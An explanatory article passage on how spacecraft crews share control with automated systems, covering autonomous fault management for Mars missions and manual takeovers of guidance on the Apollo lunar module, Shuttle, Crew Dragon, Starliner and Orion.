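person-hours a day, while four astronauts who sleep for eight hours have 64 waking hours between them. The crew obviously can't take over the monitoring, so software has to do nearly all of it.

Even with good software, managing the spacecraft would take time away from research and exploration. Managing the two systems in the station trial took up to ten minutes a week. The whole station would take nearly eight hours a week if the time grew in proportion to the number of possible faults, or about 155 hours if it grew with the number of data items. These estimates differ too much to rely on either, and the trial doesn't show that the work would fit into a crew's week.

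Automation can fail too, so adding more of it is not a complete answer. Buckland and colleagues warn that automated systems can make serious faults more frequent, either through bad design or by making the spacecraft more complex. The crew would then have one more system to understand.

NASA counts this among about 30 risks to people in space. Buckland and colleagues describe it as the risk that the crew "will not be able to keep the vehicle alive". They estimate the risk from how often past crews needed urgent help. The space station has averaged 1.7 serious faults a year that required urgent diagnosis from the ground, and it had three to four a year when it was new. Ten of the 11 crewed Apollo missions had at least one such fault.

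If such faults occur at random at a rate of *r* a year, the chance of at least one in *t* years is

1 − e^(−*rt*).

At the station's average rate, the chance of an urgent fault during a 30-day mission is about 13%. On an illustrative Mars mission of two and a half years, the crew could expect about four such faults, and probably more because the spacecraft would be fairly new. These rates come from different vehicles, so they are only a rough guide, but a Mars crew should still expect to face at least one urgent fault.

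NASA considers the risk manageable in Earth orbit and on lunar missions shorter than 30 days, where ground controllers can still help. It rates the risk as high for longer lunar missions and Mars missions, because the same fault could kill the crew.

NASA still listed the risk in September 2025, under a new name. NASA's *Risk of Adverse Mission Outcomes Due to Earth Independent Human-Systems Operations* warns that a crew without today's level of ground support may be unable to handle unexpected critical malfunctions. Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, sets out NASA's plans for Gateway, a station near the Moon that would house four astronauts and have to operate for up to 21 days without the ground. The plans for its onboard software are more ambitious than anything in the tests described here, because the software would have to manage a whole spacecraft rather than just a water analyser.

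Buckland and colleagues expect AI to help a small crew monitor its data, but maintain that it will not replace human creativity and problem-solving. They therefore want the crew to diagnose urgent faults, with software displaying the data and supporting decisions. They were judging the AI of several years ago, without a test, and AI has improved a great deal since. A fair test would give four astronauts and their software an unfamiliar fault as complex as the one in the cooling loop, with messages taking 20 minutes each way. Parisi and colleagues called for simulations of this kind in 2023.

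## How much control have astronauts kept over automated guidance?

A crew on the way to Mars would have to manage much of its own equipment and schedule because help from Earth would arrive too late. Astronauts landing earlier spacecraft faced the same problem. A lunar module had only minutes to land, and a space shuttle gliding towards a runway had only one attempt, so the ground could do little to help either. The astronauts and the onboard computer had to share the steering.

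Astronauts could take over from the automatic guidance on all five spacecraft discussed here, from the lunar module to Orion. Even under "manual control", they normally used a stick or touchscreen to send requests to a computer, which calculated how to fire the thrusters or move the control surfaces.

### A computer at the throttle

The lunar module's computer had a numbered program for each part of the descent. Program 63, or P63, ran the engine to brake the module out of orbit. P64 began a couple of kilometres above the surface and tilted the module so the crew could see where they were heading. P65 could then finish the landing automatically. According to NASA, P65 cancelled forward and sideways motion and kept the module sinking at 3 feet per second until touchdown.

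During P64 the commander could choose a different landing site without taking over. The computer displayed an angle, and he looked through the matching mark on his window scale to see where the module was going to land. After he pressed the PROCEED key, each nudge of his hand controller moved the target. Don Eyles, one of the programmers of the landing software, explained in a guide for astronauts that the same controller tilted the module if the mode switch was set to "attitude hold". A commander who lost track of the mode could therefore tilt the module when he meant to move the target.

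To take over, the commander set the mode switch to attitude hold and flicked a second switch that controlled the rate of descent. This started P66. The hand controller now set the module's tilt, and each click of the second switch made the module sink one foot per second faster or slower. The computer still ran the main engine and fired the small thrusters that held the tilt.

Running the engine was a large part of the work. Suppose the module has mass *m* and is sinking at a steady rate under the Moon's gravity *g*. If the commander tilts it by an angle *θ* to move sideways, only part of the thrust *T* still holds it up, so the engine needs

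*T* = *mg* / cos *θ*,

and the module accelerates sideways at

*a* = *g* tan *θ*.

With *g* at 1.62 metres per second squared, a 15-degree tilt requires about 3.5% more thrust and gives a sideways acceleration of 0.43 metres per second squared. Braking from 10 metres per second then takes 23 seconds. The correct thrust keeps changing because *m* falls as the engine burns fuel. In P66 the computer made these adjustments, and the commander only had to decide where to go and how fast to sink.

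Another program, P67, gave the commander the throttle as well. According to NASA's account, the agency quickly abandoned this option before Apollo 11 because simulations showed that it was too much work for the pilot. But NASA's Apollo 12 checklist still has the steps for entering P67, so the program evidently stayed in the computer as a last resort.

### Apollo 11's alarms and its landing site

All six Apollo landings ended in P66, and none in P65 or P67. The computer kept working throughout the best-known landing, Apollo 11's on 20 July 1969, although people often say that Neil Armstrong switched off a failing computer and landed by hand. The computer raised several alarms during the descent because it had more calculations to do than it had time for. Each time, it restarted, dropped the less important jobs and went on steering. Flight controllers recognised the alarms and told the crew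 to continue.

Armstrong took over because the automatic guidance was taking the module towards a crater surrounded by boulders. He switched to P66 a few hundred feet up, flew past the boulders and landed about two minutes later with less than a minute's fuel left. The alarms may have contributed indirectly, because they drew the crew's attention inside when Armstrong would otherwise have been studying the landing site. Without them, he might have moved the target earlier, in P64.

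Eyles still warned that alarms like the three Apollo 11 had within 40 seconds during P64 could be followed by worse behaviour, such as the module rocking back and forth, which might make it impossible to continue the landing. Two other alarms meant that the guidance calculation itself was failing. In that case the computer stopped the module's rotation and sent no further commands to tilt it or change the thrust. Eyles advised the crew to switch to P66 if the alarm persisted, or to abort if they could not switch.

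P66 was a good fallback if the targeting calculation was bad, because it didn't need a target. It was no help if the whole computer failed, because it ran on that computer. The module had a separate backup computer, but it was designed to get the crew back to orbit.

Commanders could take over quickly, but once they had chosen P66 they couldn't return to P65. They had practised taking over thoroughly, in simulators and in a jet-powered vehicle that imitated the module's flight. *Lunar Module Pilot Control Considerations*, a NASA technical note, covers both kinds of testing.

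Later versions of P66 gave some of the work back to the computer, which could cancel the module's horizontal speed. This helped near the ground, where the engine's exhaust blew dust outwards in sheets and a pilot watching the moving dust couldn't judge whether the module was drifting.

### The Shuttle's last 125 feet

Shuttle commanders could let the computers follow a planned path in automatic mode or use "control stick steering", in which the computers turned the commander's stick movements into commands for the control surfaces. On a normal flight, the computers flew most of the re-entry, and the commander took over a few minutes before landing.

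The computers could also have flown those last minutes. *Space Shuttle autoland design* describes a system that guided the orbiter from 10,000 feet until its main wheels touched down. It flew down a 19-degree slope to 2,000 feet, then levelled off to a 1.5-degree slope before a final flare. The designers chose a path close to the one a pilot would fly so that a pilot could take over more safely partway down.

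NASA tested part of this on early shuttle flights. On STS-2, in November 1981, the crew left the automatic mode on until well into the approach, and it recovered the orbiter from a low-energy state. On STS-3, in March 1982, Jack Lousma was to leave it on until 125 feet above the runway. Earlier in the descent, he practised taking over at set moments, moving the stick in a fixed pattern, and pressing a button to restore automatic control. He estimated he did this about ten times, and found the orbiter did not always behave as the simulator had.

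At 125 feet the orbiter was on course and at the right speed. But Lousma had trouble getting "into the loop", and "an uncomfortable situation developed", according to a 1992 entry in NASA's lessons database, which SpaceRef's *NASA Lessons Learned* (2003) reprints. He had very little time. At height *h* and speed *v*, on a path that slopes down at an angle *γ*, touchdown comes after

*t* = *h* / (*v* sin *γ*).

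At an illustrative 250 knots, or 422 feet per second, and a slope of 1.5 degrees, that is

125 / (422 × 0.026) ≈ 11 seconds.

The flare would stretch this slightly. Within those seconds Lousma had to feel how the orbiter was responding, correct it and land.

Knowledge (XXG), a copy of an encyclopedia article, gives a more specific cause. Moving the stick was supposed to disengage the automatic system, but the system controlled pitch and roll separately. Lousma rolled the stick without pitching it far enough, so the system stayed partly engaged until his pilot, Gordon Fullerton, warned him. An encyclopedia copy is weak evidence, but this account fits the NASA entry. The mistake is easy to make, because Lousma had taken over roll and could reasonably have believed he had taken over pitch too.

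AmericaSpace's *'Just Unreal What It Had Done'* (2017) quotes Charlie Bolden, an astronaut who had followed the development of the Shuttle's flight software, recalling that he and his colleagues had advised against the plan. They objected that it required someone to take control at the most demanding moment of the flight after days of weightlessness, when a person has poor balance and adjusts more slowly to forces.

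### Should the computer land the Shuttle?

STS-3 changed few minds because both sides could cite it. Pilots could argue that the commander should fly the whole approach to get used to the orbiter before reaching the runway, while supporters of automation could argue that the computer had flown well and the trouble began when a person took over. The lessons database supported the second argument. The final part of the descent involves fairly complex flare manoeuvres, it said, and a pilot might be expected to have difficulty retaking command there. It recommended testing the automatic system all the way to a stop on the runway.

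NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel agreed. Its *Annual Report* (1992) pointed out that the shuttle's automatic landing system still needed the crew to take part and had never flown the orbiter to touchdown. The panel thought a certified system would reduce risk if the weather turned bad after the orbiter had left orbit, or if the windshield was damaged. It also mentioned several landing anomalies in the previous year, including an extremely short landing on STS-37. By then NASA was planning longer flights, which added to the concern about a commander's condition after weeks in space.

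Supporters of manual landing had a good argument about skill. A commander landed the orbiter at most once per mission, and if the computer did it instead, the commander might never have landed one before the computer failed. The Houston engineers had the same worry about people who supervise life support. It was less serious for the Shuttle because commanders made hundreds of practice approaches in a modified business jet that flew like the orbiter, and they could have kept doing so with an automatic system on board. But the jet could not reproduce landing after two weeks without gravity, which weakened the case for pilots as much as the case against late takeovers.

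The choice comes down to three probabilities. Let *a* be the chance that the automatic system fails on a landing, *k* the chance that a late takeover then ends badly, and *m* the chance that an ordinary piloted landing ends badly. The automatic system is safer if

*ak* < *m*.

If half of all late takeovers would end badly and pilots crash once in 2,000 landings (both numbers are invented), *a* has to be below one in a thousand. By the rule of three, showing that with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 clean automatic landings, but the Shuttle flew only 135 missions in 30 years. While designing the system, NASA had made 36 unpowered automatic approaches and landings in a Convair 990 airliner. Even if all 36 counted as clean trials of the Shuttle itself, the upper limit on *a* would be about 8%. Supporters therefore could never have proved their case by flying and would have needed to rely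 on analysis and simulation, but on STS-3 the simulator had differed from the orbiter.

The panel reported in March 1992 that NASA was preparing to test automatic landing all the way to touchdown. NASA planned the test for STS-53 that December but cancelled it before the flight. The Shuttle never landed under full automatic control.

NASA returned to the idea after the loss of Columbia in 2003. If an orbiter was too damaged to carry people home, the crew could now shelter on the space station, but NASA would still have to bring down the empty orbiter. Some essential steps, such as lowering the landing gear, required a person to operate a switch in the cockpit. From 2006, Shuttles therefore carried a cable that a crew could install before leaving. The cable, which no crew ever had to use, connected those switches to the computers so that controllers on the ground could operate them.

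NASA was prepared to trust the same untested automatic landing system once nobody was on board. This was consistent, because a crewed orbiter had a well-trained pilot who could land it, while an empty one would otherwise have been discarded in the ocean.

### Crew Dragon's touchscreens

Crew Dragon, built by SpaceX, normally flies to the station and docks without anyone steering. The astronauts watch the approach on touchscreens. If something looks wrong, they can order the capsule to hold its position, back away or abandon the approach, and the automatic system carries out the order. A command such as "retreat" is a simple case of goal-based commanding. The astronauts can also fly the capsule by hand, using controls on the same screens.

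On Crew Dragon's first crewed flight, in May 2020, Doug Hurley and Bob Behnken tested the manual controls twice. Hurley flew the first test on launch day, far from the station, to see how the capsule turned and held its attitude. He flew the second the next day, a little over 200 metres from the station, where he could also try small movements towards and away from it. He then gave control back to the automated system, which docked the capsule.

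Both were handling tests, and they showed that a trained pilot could steer with a touchscreen, which many pilots had doubted, and hand control back close to the station without trouble. Because nothing had failed when Hurley took over, the flight showed little about how well a crew would notice a fault and choose when to intervene.

### Starliner loses its forward thrusters

Boeing's Starliner had a failure on its first crewed flight, in June 2024. Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams began the flight with two hours of planned hand-flying on launch day. Boeing's *Starliner Manual Piloting Demonstrations Successful* (2024) describes how they pointed the antenna and solar panels by hand and turned the capsule to the angle it would need for re-entry. They also practised finding their orientation from the stars in case all three flight computers failed at once, and sped the capsule up and slowed it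 down to rehearse breaking away from the station.

The next day, as Starliner approached the station, its fault protection switched off five thrusters at the back of the capsule because their performance was outside set limits. Starliner could no longer move forwards and had lost some control over pitch and yaw, so it no longer had full control in all six degrees of freedom (movement along three axes and rotation about them).

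The rest of the docking shows how many ways there are to divide authority over a spacecraft:

1. Wilmore held the capsule by hand about 200 metres from the station.
2. Engineers on the ground test-fired the thrusters one at a time and put four of the five back into use, overriding the onboard software.
3. Mission managers decided that Starliner now had enough working thrusters to continue.
4. The automatic system flew the final approach and docked, more than an hour late.

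CBS News' *Boeing's Starliner successfully docks with space station after challenging rendezvous* (2024) and NASA's *Boeing’s Crew Flight Test on Starliner Docks to Station* both describe this sequence. Wilmore kept the capsule steady while other people got the thrusters back. His flying was therefore important, but it didn't rescue the docking, because no pilot could have pushed the capsule forwards with thrusters that were switched off.

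Boeing had announced on launch day, before the thrusters failed, that the crew would do more manual flying before docking. The crew flew manually for about an hour along the final approach line, according to Boeing's *CFT Commander Rates Starliner Handling of Manual Flying Tests* (2024). The thruster problems made part of this planned test necessary. Some people later wondered whether hand-flying had overworked the thrusters, but NASA's investigators concluded that it "did not specifically contribute" to the shutdowns, as SpaceQ (2026) reports.

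### Was it right to overrule the software?

On the day, Boeing's programme manager, Mark Nappi, told reporters that the thrusters all seemed to be firing normally and had probably just failed to match the specifications in the software. He called the problems "pretty small". If he was right, the software had raised a false alarm and the engineers had corrected it.

NASA's investigation, published in February 2026, makes this look too optimistic. The investigators thought the most probable causes were propellant partly vaporising before it reached the thrusters, and Teflon valve seals swelling out of shape and restricting the flow. The thrusters were weak, so the limits had probably caught a real fault. Aerospace America noted that the root cause was still unknown when the report came out.

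Yet the investigators also approved of the decision to turn the thrusters back on and dock. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), they judged that backing away to try again, or going straight home, could have made the thrusters worse and put the crew at greater risk. The software's rule made sense for a single weak thruster, which can often be left off while others do its work, but not once it had disabled so many that the capsule was stuck. The people on the ground could take that into account, which the rule had no way to do. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote that "flight rules were appropriately challenged" in a letter that NASASpaceflight (2026) reproduces.

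The crew thought highly of Starliner's controls. Pilots rate handling from one, the best, to ten, and Wilmore said he had been tempted to give the first "one" of his career. He later told reporters that Starliner had "the most capability" of any spacecraft, partly because it was so easy to switch between manual and automatic control. It also has a backup mode in which the hand controllers operate the thrusters directly (Barber, 2025). This mode would help if the computers failed, but not with a shortage of thrust, which was Starliner's actual problem. A handling score is also a poor guide to how many thrusters a capsule can safely lose.

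NASA eventually decided to bring Starliner home without its crew, and the spacecraft undocked and landed automatically that September. One of the crew module's thrusters failed on the way down. Only one other thruster could control the same axis, and the investigators wrote that losing it too would have killed a crew. Managers had the option of leaving the crew behind because Starliner could fly with nobody on board, which the Shuttle had needed a special cable to do.

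Isaacman classed the flight as a Type A mishap, NASA's most serious category, and said no crew would fly on Starliner until engineers had understood and corrected the thruster faults. Spaceflight Now (2026) reported in June that even the next uncrewed flight had no firm date and could be up to a year away.

### Seventy minutes at Orion's controls

Orion, the capsule for NASA's Artemis missions to the Moon, also flies itself most of the time, including during large engine burns. Later crews will have to dock with a lunar lander, so NASA wanted to know how Orion handled with people at the controls. The agency planned a test for the first crewed flight, Artemis II, using the rocket's discarded upper stage as a target. The stage carried a marker about two feet across for the crew to aim at.

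Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026, and the test began about three hours later. The astronauts switched Orion to manual mode and flew it towards the stage and away again for about 70 minutes while mission control monitored the spacecraft. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Update* reports that they completed the demonstration successfully and that Orion then backed away with an automatic burn. According to Astronomy's *Artemis Orion spacecraft passes docking demo with flying colors*, the pilot, Victor Glover, told the ground that Orion's small movements were "quite tight and very nicely balanced".

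Three days later, on the way to the Moon, Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen took turns in a second test. Starlust's *Artemis II astronauts Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen complete manual piloting demo* (2026) reports that the test lasted 41 minutes and that the pair tried two thruster modes, one with six degrees of freedom and one with three. The test was useful because the person nearest the controls in an emergency may not be the mission's pilot.

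NASA described the first test as a way to gain experience that is hard to get on the ground, and the earlier flights support that. Lousma had found differences between the simulator and the orbiter, and Wilmore found Starliner more precise than its simulator. But Orion never touched the upper stage and had no faults during the test. The test is good evidence that its crew can fly the capsule close to another spacecraft when it is working properly. No crew has yet docked Orion by hand with a lander, or with part of its thruster system switched off.

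### Time to take over

All five vehicles let the crew change modes within seconds, so switching was rarely the problem. The vehicles differed much more in how long the crew then had to get used to flying.

| Vehicle | How the crew takes over | Time before it matters | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar module | Commander sets one switch and clicks another; no return to P65 | About two minutes on Apollo 11 | Simulators and a training vehicle; used on all six landings |
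| Shuttle | Commander or pilot moves the stick or presses a button | About 11 seconds on STS-3 | Piloted landings constantly; a takeover at 125 feet once in flight |
| Crew Dragon | Astronaut selects manual control on a touchscreen | Can wait or back away | Two flight tests in 2020 |
| Starliner | Astronaut selects manual mode and uses a hand controller | Can wait; the crew flew for about an hour | Two hours the day before docking |
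| Orion | Astronaut selects manual mode and uses a hand controller | Can back away | Two flight tests in 2026 |

A capsule near a space station can usually stop, so its crew can take over early, look at the data and consult ground controllers. Wilmore held position while engineers tested thrusters one by one, and the delay was little more than an hour. The Shuttle landed as a glider and could not stop 125 feet above the runway. This is why pilots and engineers argued for years over who should land it, while automatic docking has caused much less dispute.

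Waiting is not always a safe option, however. Starliner's investigators thought backing away might have been more dangerous than continuing, because each extra firing strained the thrusters further. Waiting also won't help a crew landing on the Moon, who will again burn fuel for every second they spend looking for a better landing site.
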